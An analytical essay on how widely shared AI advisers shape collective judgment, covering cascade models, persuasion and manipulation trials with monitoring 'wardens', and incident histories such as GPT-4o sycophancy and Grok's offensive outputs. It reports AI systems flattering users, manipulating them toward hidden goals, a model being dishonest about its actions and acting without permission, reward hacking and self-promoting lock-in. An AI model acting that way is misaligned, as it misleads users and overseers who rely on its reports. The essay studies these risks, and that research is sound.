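In 2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly asked for personal advice. About half of Americans now ask AI about money, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that when Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Some users asked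 about medication doses or caring for infants.

Many people seem to act on an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of them said they had followed the advice, and the figure stayed above 60% when the advice was high-stakes. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the overall rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

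These are people's own reports, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The advice was nearly always sensible. The trial therefore shows that people are willing to act on a chatbot's suggestions, but not how many would follow bad advice.

### One verdict, many readers

People who check a claim online often see an AI's verdict together with the reactions of earlier readers, many of whom saw the same verdict. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. Readers take turns judging one news story. Each has a private impression of whether the story is true, and this impression is correct with probability q. Everyone sees the same AI verdict, which is correct with probability a, and the judgments of earlier readers, but not their private impressions.

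To combine these clues, the model converts each into log-odds. A clue that is correct with probability x has the weight:

L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The weight counts as positive if the clue suggests that the story is true, and negative if it suggests that it is false. If true and false stories are equally common, a reader's total is:

±L(a) for the AI's verdict, plus ±L(q) for each earlier judgment that revealed a private impression, plus ±L(q) for her own impression

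A reader judges the story true if the total is positive. An earlier reader's judgment counts toward that total only if it revealed something about her own impression. If she would have given the same answer whatever her impression, later readers learn nothing new from it.

Suppose a reader's impression is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7) and the AI is right 85% of the time (a = 0.85). Her impression then weighs 0.85 and the AI's verdict weighs 1.73. If the AI calls the story false and the first reader thinks it is true, her total is −0.89, so she calls it false. She would also have called it false if her impression had agreed with the AI, so the next reader learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. Whenever a is at least as high as q, rational readers all copy the AI, whether it is right or wrong, so the crowd adds no evidence and corrects none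 of the AI's mistakes.

If the AI is right only 60% of the time, its verdict weighs 0.41. This is less than the weight of the first reader's own impression, so she follows her impression. If she agrees with the AI, the public evidence for its verdict rises to 1.25. That outweighs any single impression, so everyone after her copies the AI. If she disagrees, the evidence is 0.44 against the AI, and the next reader still follows his own impression. If he also disagrees, the evidence against the AI reaches 1.29, and everyone after him copies the opposite verdict. If he agrees with the AI, the evidence returns to 0.41 in its favor.

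When the AI is right, the crowd's chance of ending up right is therefore x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7x, which gives about 89%. When the AI is wrong, two readers in a row must contradict it, so the chance is y = 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3y, or about 62%. These figures are the same for any AI that readers trust more than a coin toss but less than their own impressions. They depend on how accurate people believe the AI to be, which may differ from its true accuracy. With q = 0.7, the crowd is right this often:

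| True accuracy of the AI | If readers trust it less than themselves | If they trust it at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 81% | 70% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

A better adviser can therefore make a crowd less accurate. If the adviser's accuracy rises from 69% to 71%, and readers know this, the crowd's accuracy drops from 80% to 71% because people stop contributing what they know. Letting the AI lead helps only when it is right more than about 84.5% of the time. If following a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the AI has to be right about 96% of the time. The worst case is a weak adviser that people overrate. If they overrate one that is right 55% of the time, the crowd does worse than a single reader would alone.

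### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Suppose ten readers in a row agree with an AI that is right 85% of the time. An outsider who treats them as ten independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to one, and higher with each further reader who agrees. The true odds stay below six to one however many agree, because the AI's verdict is the only evidence behind their answers.

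Crowds can mislead in this way without any AI, because readers also copy one another. With the 60% AI, only about two people's impressions reach the record, on average, before everyone else starts copying. A strong shared AI reduces that number to zero, and its verdict reaches many separate conversations about the same story. Somebody who hears it from a colleague, a cousin and a neighbour may mistake it for three independent opinions.

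This is a problem for any scheme that uses people to check an AI. Forethought's proposal for AI-written notes, for example, relies on readers' ratings to catch bad notes. If readers see the AI's prediction before they rate a note, their agreement with it could be very weak evidence that the note is good.

### How people weighed a real AI verdict

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment, which produced 480 sequences of judgments. In each sequence, 11 people took turns judging one of 40 news stories. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's verdict before forming an impression, and in the remaining third they recorded an impression before seeing the verdict.

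The AI was right about 75% of the stories. People's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. Rational readers who knew this would have given the AI about 18 times as much weight as an impression, and all 11 in a sequence would have copied it. But only about 65% of the people who went first agreed with the AI. All 11 agreed with it in 4% of sequences when its verdict came before their own impression and in 12% when it came after.

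From these choices, Lu and colleagues estimated how much each clue had influenced people. In the 160 sequences where people recorded an impression before seeing the AI's verdict, the average user gave the AI about half the weight of their own impression (0.49, with a plausible range of 0.33 to 0.67). One AI verdict counted for as much as about three and a half earlier readers' judgments in those sequences, and about six readers' judgments when people saw the AI first. An adviser therefore probably influences people less if they form an opinion before seeing its verdict.

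Users varied widely around the average. About 46% trusted themselves well above the AI, about 20% gave the AI at least equal weight, and the remaining 34% fitted neither description clearly. If a fifth of the public followed a faulty adviser, most people would get the wrong answer to a question that 60% would get right alone. If 70% would get it right alone, most people would still be right unless others copied the adviser's followers.

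Wrong verdicts from the AI made groups less accurate in the experiment. On stories the AI misjudged, most of the group was right in 32.5% of sequences when the verdict came first and in 37.5% when it came later, compared with about 54% without AI. On stories the AI got right, the majority was right 71% of the time. Overall, the AI raised the share of correct majorities from about 54% to about 62%, so a town that looked only at average accuracy would miss the harm.

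However, the AI misjudged only about ten of the 40 stories. About a third of groups decided against its verdict whether or not it was right, but agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on one story to 100% on another. This range suggests that readers had similar impressions of particular stories, whereas the model treats their impressions as independent. Adding more human judges may therefore help less than the model implies, for the same reason that adding more brands of AI does.

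### Giving people different signals

Lu and colleagues also used the model to test diversity, simulating crowds of 60 people in which 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% too much. When everyone saw the same verdict from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the crowd was right 85% of the time and corrected 19% of the AI's mistakes. Giving each person a separate verdict of the same accuracy raised the crowd's accuracy to 99%, and the crowd corrected 99% of the cases in which the shared verdict would have been wrong. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, separate verdicts raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

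Heavy reliance did little damage in the crowds whose members received separate verdicts, because a person who copied her adviser still passed on new evidence. When everyone has the same adviser, people who copy it only repeat the same evidence.

The simulation assumes that the verdicts are independent, but real models' verdicts are not. If a fifth of the AI's errors had a common cause, the crowd's accuracy would be about 97% instead of 99%. If half did, it would be about 93%. Both figures are still above 85%, but they also assume that each of the 60 people gets a different signal, and a market with five advisers can provide at most five.

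Lu and colleagues also tested calling in an expert when a crowd was slow to agree. When readers trust the AI less than themselves, the crowd takes slightly longer to settle if the AI is wrong. In the mixed crowd with the 85% AI, this rule sent only 13% of cases to an expert and raised the share of mistakes corrected from 19% to 31%. People who trusted the AI too much copied it immediately, so there was no delay to detect.

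### Losing trust in a bad adviser

Users might protect themselves by learning which advisers to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American psychology students. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mainly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

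In one experiment, students discussed a series of questions with an AI. The fifth was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. When students learned the right answer after every discussion, an AI that had been right on the first four questions talked 67% of them out of their correct answer on the fifth, compared with 21% for an AI that had been wrong on the first four. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable AI and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

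Users can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but in this study they needed prompt and clear evidence of its mistakes. Trust was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the AI proved reliable. On questions where students were unsure and got no feedback, the AI persuaded about 89% of them regardless of its record.

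A good adviser with a rare blind spot resembles the AI that had been right four times. If 70% of voters start with the right answer and 67% of those change their minds, 77% of all voters end up wrong. When the same reliable AI stated an answer without discussing it, only 25% of students gave up their correct one. At that rate, just under half of the voters would end up wrong. A short label on an article may therefore be safer than a chatbot that can defend its verdict, although the label is also less able to correct a reader who is confidently mistaken.

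Students answering puzzles had nothing to lose, and the AI was told to persuade them with any argument, including false ones. Voters who care about a flood barrier might resist more. But they would also get less feedback, because they wouldn't learn within five minutes whether the barrier was a good idea.

Arguing with the adviser isn't a dependable way to check it either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a business case. When they questioned its recommendation, it gave more supporting statistics, then apologised and flattered them, but kept its original conclusion. The researchers recommended checking facts outside the chat. Newer models may concede more readily, but a user learns no more by arguing with an adviser that gives way to every objection.

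### How far a chatbot can move opinion

People are harder to move on political questions than on puzzles. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The models tried to persuade them of a chosen position, and participants moved towards it by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

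Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their persuasive effect. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A careful reader who asks for more evidence could therefore end up worse informed.

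Outside an experiment, few people may be willing to sit through a long political argument with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. This limit protects people much less from a biased adviser, because the user starts the conversation and wants the details.

There is also evidence that people can rate an adviser highly without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. Skilled forecasters likewise were not detectably drawn towards the models' estimates, though the test was too small to rule out an effect. Studies that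 measure only trust or stated opinions may therefore overstate how much advice changes behaviour.

Flattery may also make a shared adviser's errors less uniform. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research that found models' advice more sycophantic than people's, meaning that it agreed too readily with whoever asked. Two neighbours with opposite views of the barrier could both come away more confident. That would harm their judgment, and their discussions with each other even more, but it wouldn't push the whole town towards the same wrong answer.

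### Trials of protective advisers

A defensive AI is supposed to use this influence on the user's behalf. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with the help of an AI, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund. Half of the participants also had a "warden", a separate model that read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

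The manipulative AI got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is an encouraging sign that defenders can keep up. It helped even though Google made both models. But the manipulator never saw the warnings, so it could not practise against them.

False alarms were the main drawback. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If losing a good decision is as bad as being manipulated, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. If being manipulated is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to about 2.4%. An adviser that warns constantly is hard to justify for everyday chats, but may suit large investments or decisions about access to private files.

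In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter approach with 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that occasionally steered them. In one group, when a classifier detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a short warning that users could dismiss. That group followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% in the group without a dog. Neither making users write a reply to each warning nor briefing them beforehand clearly helped.

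The successful warnings did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. This suggests that they resisted because the software prompted them to. If it failed, they might have little protection, since the skills they would need to notice a faulty adviser had not improved. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which mistaken monitors steered users away from accurate information.

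A plain written warning avoids that danger. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a few sentences to read, explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present evidence selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the chatbot's effect on political opinions by about 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI in general. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no measurable added effect.

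The result conflicts with that of *AI Watchdog*, where a briefing failed, but that trial had only about 30 people in each group and concerned hotels and presentations instead of politics. It's less clear whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments the chatbot was always trying to persuade, so resistance was usually sensible. If the same warning also halved the effect of an adviser that correctly exposed a slanted article, much of the warning's benefit would disappear. A warning is still worth testing alongside every protective adviser, because it is easy to give and can't share an AI's blind spot.

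### Following reliance over several years

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and the longest follow-up was about a month. Over several years, people could learn their adviser's weak points or stop forming opinions before asking it. A field experiment would have to follow whole communities to find out, because neighbours influence one another.

Researchers could recruit about 100 people in each of many towns for a three-year trial of free advisers. In some towns, every participant would get the same adviser. In others, each participant would get one of five advisers built on separate base models. In a third set of towns, participants would get no adviser. Every three months, participants would judge new claims, recording their opinion before and after seeing the adviser's verdict. They would also judge some claims without help, which would show whether their own skill was changing.

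The researchers would make a few of the verdicts deliberately wrong, on harmless subjects such as old sports results. In the towns with five advisers, only one adviser would give each wrong verdict. Half of the participants would learn of the mistakes within a day, and the other half at the end of the year. The researchers would mainly measure how often people abandoned a correct opinion for a wrong verdict, and whether this became more or less common. They could also record how often neighbours corrected each other after discussing a claim.

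A study would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% in how often people follow a planted mistake, if everyone answered independently. But neighbours' answers will be somewhat alike. If the correlation within towns is 0.02, each group would need about three times as many people, or about 4,650 across 47 towns of about 100 people each.

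If more than about 29% of people still followed planted mistakes after three years, even when those mistakes were corrected promptly, one faulty adviser could mislead a town on a question that 70% would otherwise get right. If far fewer people followed them in the towns with five advisers, that would show that neighbours with different advisers correct each other. If skill declined equally in both kinds of town, diversity would not be enough, and towns would need to keep some people in practice without AI.

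To get consent, the researchers would have to tell participants that some verdicts might be wrong. A very similar warning halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so the trial would understate how much people normally rely on their advisers. If the researchers gave the notice only once, at the start, they could at least see whether its effect wears off.

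## How soon a shared fault is found and repaired

Users learn to distrust a bad adviser only if somebody shows them its mistakes. How soon that happens depends largely on how obvious the mistakes are. Ordinary users immediately recognise a loud fault, such as gibberish or praise for Hitler, but a quiet fault, such as a slight lean on a moral or political question, produces answers that look normal. Companies have repaired several loud faults within days. Much less is known about quiet ones, partly because any list of them leaves out those not yet found.

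### Flattery and hate speech

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation), and on Monday they started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The fault had lasted about five days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users and one default personality.

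The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial compared the right versions, but user approval was the wrong measure because people enjoy flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own published rules prohibited sycophancy.

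Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and it seems to have kept that promise at least once. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026, before its planned October launch, because the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission.

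xAI's chatbot Grok had two faults that were even more conspicuous, because it answers questions in public on X. At about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt. For several hours, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within hours, but that xAI took more than a day to explain them. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its code review, and did not say who had made it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

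Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI made a code change that fed outdated instructions to Grok. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours. They ran experiments to find the lines responsible, deleted the old code and restructured the system.

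Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed or what the promised monitoring team was doing overnight. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had introduced, and whether tests before either update had given any warning.

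A provider's monitoring can miss a fault that is obvious to users. When Grok started writing nonsense to some users in August 2026, xAI said its services remained operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

### Two slower repairs in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a less obvious problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in any session left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered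 scores by 3% on one test, and removed it four days later.

Anthropic had begun investigating in early March. But the changes affected different users at different times, and the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. Programmers can supply these because bad code often fails when they run it.

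OpenAI took even longer to resolve an odder fault. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The company noticed that month but was not alarmed. When goblins became even more common in GPT-5.4, staff found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to ordinary answers, probably in part because OpenAI trained later models on earlier models' text. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also learned the habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against it.

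| What users saw | Time until the first effective repair |
|---|---|
| Grok praised Hitler | 16 hours |
| Claude Code wrote slightly worse code | 4 days |
| ChatGPT flattered its users | About 5 days |
| Claude Code forgot its earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code reasoned less before answering | 34 days |
| ChatGPT mentioned goblins | About 4 months |

Subtler faults generally took longer to repair. The slightly worse code is an exception, probably because Anthropic was already investigating when it appeared. The evidence is a handful of cases, reported mostly by the companies responsible, and it leaves out any faults that were never found. The goblin fault was also easier to study than an adviser's slight bias toward one side of an argument would be, because a computer can count the word "goblin."

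### What would reveal a quiet fault

OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing users who had chosen the Nerdy personality with users who hadn't. It could not have made this comparison if everyone had chosen that personality. Subtle faults in an adviser can be found only by comparison with something that doesn't share them, such as another adviser, a known answer or people who did not use the adviser.

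Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, and its most popular adviser gets 50 out of 1,000 factual questions wrong. The adviser also leans slightly towards flood barriers, which raises support for them among its users by three percentage points.

| Comparison | When half the town uses the adviser | When everyone has used it for years |
|---|---|---|
| Another adviser with independent errors | Contradicts it on 47 or 48 of the 50 mistakes | Has closed, or survives by training on the popular adviser's answers |
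| A known answer | An answer key written by experts exposes all 50 mistakes | The experts wrote the key with the adviser's help, so it contains the same mistakes |
| People who don't use it | 50,000 people, easily enough to detect the lean | None |

These comparisons weaken well before the last column. If the experts accept half of the adviser's mistakes while writing their key, the adviser will seem to make only 25 mistakes, though its accuracy hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point lean, a survey needs about 2,200 non-users, even if it also questions every user. Once about 98% of adults use the adviser, the town has too few of them. The remaining non-users are also likely to be unusual, and they talk to neighbours who use it. Old surveys could still show a change in opinion but not its cause.

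Moral and spiritual questions have no known answer. In a passage Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic reports finding sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both above the generally lower rate. People who ask about a rash or a mortgage sometimes find out that the advice was bad, but someone told that a dream was a message from a dead relative probably never will.

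A flip test still works when everyone uses the same adviser, because it compares the adviser with itself. It would show whether the adviser rates a barrier more favorably when one party proposes it than when another does, but not whether it rates barriers too favorably regardless of who proposes them.

### When a fault protects itself

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what happens when AI systems do most of the work of building tools like these. One of the two main risks it names is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. Developers without a reliable measure of a good answer have to train on a substitute, such as whether people found an explanation helpful. A strong enough tool may then become very good at giving explanations that satisfy people without clarifying anything. Rewarding GPT-4o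 for users' thumbs-up ratings caused a crude version of this. Developers could have another AI system judge the answers, but its subtle errors might grow as each system trains the next.

The other risk is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre AI adviser that is released early could keep its lead by praising itself and disparaging its rivals, and its owner would have a commercial reason to allow this. If someone then found a fault in the adviser and published it, users would ask the adviser itself whether to believe the report.

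Forethought doubts that building such tools now, rather than waiting until they are better, makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will have the advantage of being first whenever people build them. If everyone who worries about lock-in stays out, somebody less careful will get there first. The argument is fairly convincing for advisers that track misinformation. Good ones currently need editorial judgement, which responsible developers tend to have more of, but automation will make that advantage less important. The argument is weaker for tools that help with conceptual questions, because Forethought itself worries that people may adopt them before anyone can evaluate them. A forecasting tool that becomes popular early at least builds up a record that people can check.

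### Evidence that circulates

A provider may also learn from people its adviser has influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. A group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user takes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count their own evidence twice, pass their overconfident beliefs back to the AI, and count the same evidence again in the next round.

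Let n be the number of users, a the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means finding it as trustworthy as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies old evidence by:

Loop factor = n × a × b

If the factor is below 1, old evidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only steadily, and Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is then certain not to converge on the truth. After 50 trips, a piece of evidence has about 0.5% of its original weight if the factor is 0.9, and 117 times its original weight if the factor is 1.1. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

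A mistake in the adviser's early answers would circulate in the same way. Later measurements would correct the mistake below the threshold, but above it, repairing the adviser once might not be enough, because its users would pass the old mistake back.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up. If the early measurements of 100 users err in different directions, most of the errors cancel and the group may settle on a nearly correct value. A large population also doesn't necessarily pass the lock-in threshold. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the loop factor equals b, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Splitting the users among five separate advisers would lower a loop factor of 1.1 to 0.22 if the individual weights stayed the same. Even if each group locked in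 its own mistake, the groups could compare their answers.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small OpenAI language model. It played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played a trusted authority that summarised everyone's opinions and told them the summary. The opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics tested. But 100 copies of one model are much more alike than 100 people, and the simulation gave them no new evidence from outside the loop.

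Qiu and colleagues took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly for the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. When OpenAI switched to a new version, the trend turned downwards in all three cases they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety declined after a switch, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

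This is weak evidence that models and users reinforce each other's beliefs. Other changes over the year could have affected what people asked about, and Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may also write about fewer subjects without changing their minds, and people who agree aren't necessarily wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials instead, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

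### No flood to settle the argument

In the mathematical model, users reach the truth below the threshold only because they keep taking new measurements. A long reflection might not provide any. Suppose humanity asks whether digital minds are conscious, and everyone consults an adviser that wrongly concludes that they are. People might then give the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, which is Forethought's example of epistemic misalignment. If the adviser made the opposite mistake, people might mistreat minds that do feel. Later events might not reveal either mistake, since a mind without feelings could still describe having them.

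The closest substitute for a measurement is what people think before they consult the adviser. If they stop forming their own views first, the only evidence left is what the adviser and its users have already told each other, and growing agreement would be a poor reason to end the reflection. Some groups could use a different adviser, or none, and compare their reasons with everyone else's before any irreversible choice. They would have to start before one adviser had shaped most of the available arguments.

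Researchers could also test advisers on past moral mistakes that people now recognise. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that they can be tested on forecasting events they can't already know about. A similar model trained on text up to 1750 might show whether a way of reasoning leads towards or away from the case against slavery. But the test would score answers by present-day views, so it couldn't show where those views are mistaken.

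### Which repairs could be faster

After its outage in 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages. Providers of advisers can do the same, and a large provider can learn more from each stage. Suppose that 1% of users complain on a normal day. Among n users, the number of complaints varies from day to day by about √(0.01n). A fault that adds a fraction d of users to the complaints becomes noticeable within a day if:

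d > 3 × √(0.01/n)

A provider with 500 million users can try an update on 5 million of them and notice an increase in complaints of about 0.013 percentage points. A provider with 100,000 users would try it on 1,000, and complaints would have to nearly double before it noticed. Real complaints vary for many other reasons, as Anthropic found, so both providers would need a larger increase than this. Size clearly helps a provider find faults that annoy people, but not faults they enjoy, such as flattery, which could even reduce complaints. A staged release also wouldn't expose a hidden loyalty that is activated by a password.

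For these quieter faults, the provider could keep a random group of users on an older version for six months and compare what the two groups come to believe. About 2,200 people in the older-version group would be enough to detect a shift of three percentage points if the other group is very large. Once everyone uses the adviser, this is probably the best substitute for a comparison with non-users, though it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The provider would also need better measurements than OpenAI's trial had. It could ask both groups about claims that events later settle, and have reviewers judge their reasons without knowing which version each person used. Outsiders can't run this comparison if companies withdraw old models without notice, which Platformer reported was becoming the norm.

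Outside monitors can test for mistakes the provider would rather not look for. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing articles about them. Multiple models still gave misinformation afterwards, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee a repair. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on public evaluations, which could cost less than building a rival adviser. With open audit trails, these organisations could also check how an adviser reached a verdict. On moral questions, they would still need to compare its verdicts with those of other advisers or people.

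Public incident reports would help rivals most. Once OpenAI had explained how it missed sycophancy, other providers could test for it before their next updates. But companies now decide what to disclose. In its account of the May incident, xAI did not say who had changed the prompt. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also not said whether the same change explained answers that questioned the Holocaust's death toll. A regulator could require each report to include the cause, the number of people affected and the tests that failed to catch the fault.

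### Records that would settle it

To find out whether concentration speeds up repair, researchers would need a record of when each fault began, who first reported it, when the provider confirmed it and when the repair reached every user. They would then have to calculate how long the average user spends with a faulty adviser. Suppose every provider has one serious fault a year. If a single provider serves everybody and repairs its fault in two days, the average user is exposed for two days a year. If five equal providers each take five days, the average user is exposed for five. The single provider does better on this measure, but its fault affects the whole population at once.

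The record would also need an estimate of how many faults nobody has found. Suppose that a provider's staff find 30 faults in an adviser and outside testers find 20, with 12 on both lists. The outside testers found 40% of the faults the staff knew about. If they also found 40% of all faults, there are 50 in total. The two teams have found 38 between them, so 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the subtlest faults are likely to escape both teams.

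A more direct test would be to plant slight, harmless biases in experimental advisers and time how long monitors take to find them. Some monitors would have only one adviser to examine, while others could also question rival advisers and people who use none. If both groups were equally fast, relying on a single adviser would do little to hide subtle faults. If the monitors with only one adviser took much longer, an adviser that everyone used could have an excellent record of quick repairs and still mislead people for years.

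## How many good advisers a society can pay for

Rival advisers make it easier to find faults that are hard to notice, but each adviser costs money. The same budget could buy one adviser that rarely errs or several that err more often. So far companies and their customers have made that choice, and several economic forces push them towards a small number of providers.

### Why users gather around a few providers

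Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI product into three parts: a large fixed cost to train the base model, a much smaller one to adapt it to a use such as medical advice, and a small cost for each additional question it answers. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a finding that such spending roughly tripled each year. If it has kept growing at that rate, the computing to train a leading model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. This extrapolation leaves out trial runs and salaries.

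ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Spread over that many people, $3.8 billion is about $3 each, while a provider with ten million users would have to recover $380 from each. The same base model can also be used to write code and plan holidays, so a company that already sells those services can add a defensive AI for little more than the cost of adapting the model. A charity that wanted to offer only an adviser would have to pay the whole training bill or rent a base model from one of the companies it hoped to hold accountable.

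Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two. For example, if training costs triple every year while the income available to pay them doubles, a market that supports nine leading providers today will support six next year and four the year after. They don't know whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. They also describe a newer force, which is that a company whose models are the best at programming can use them to build its next model sooner and extend its lead.

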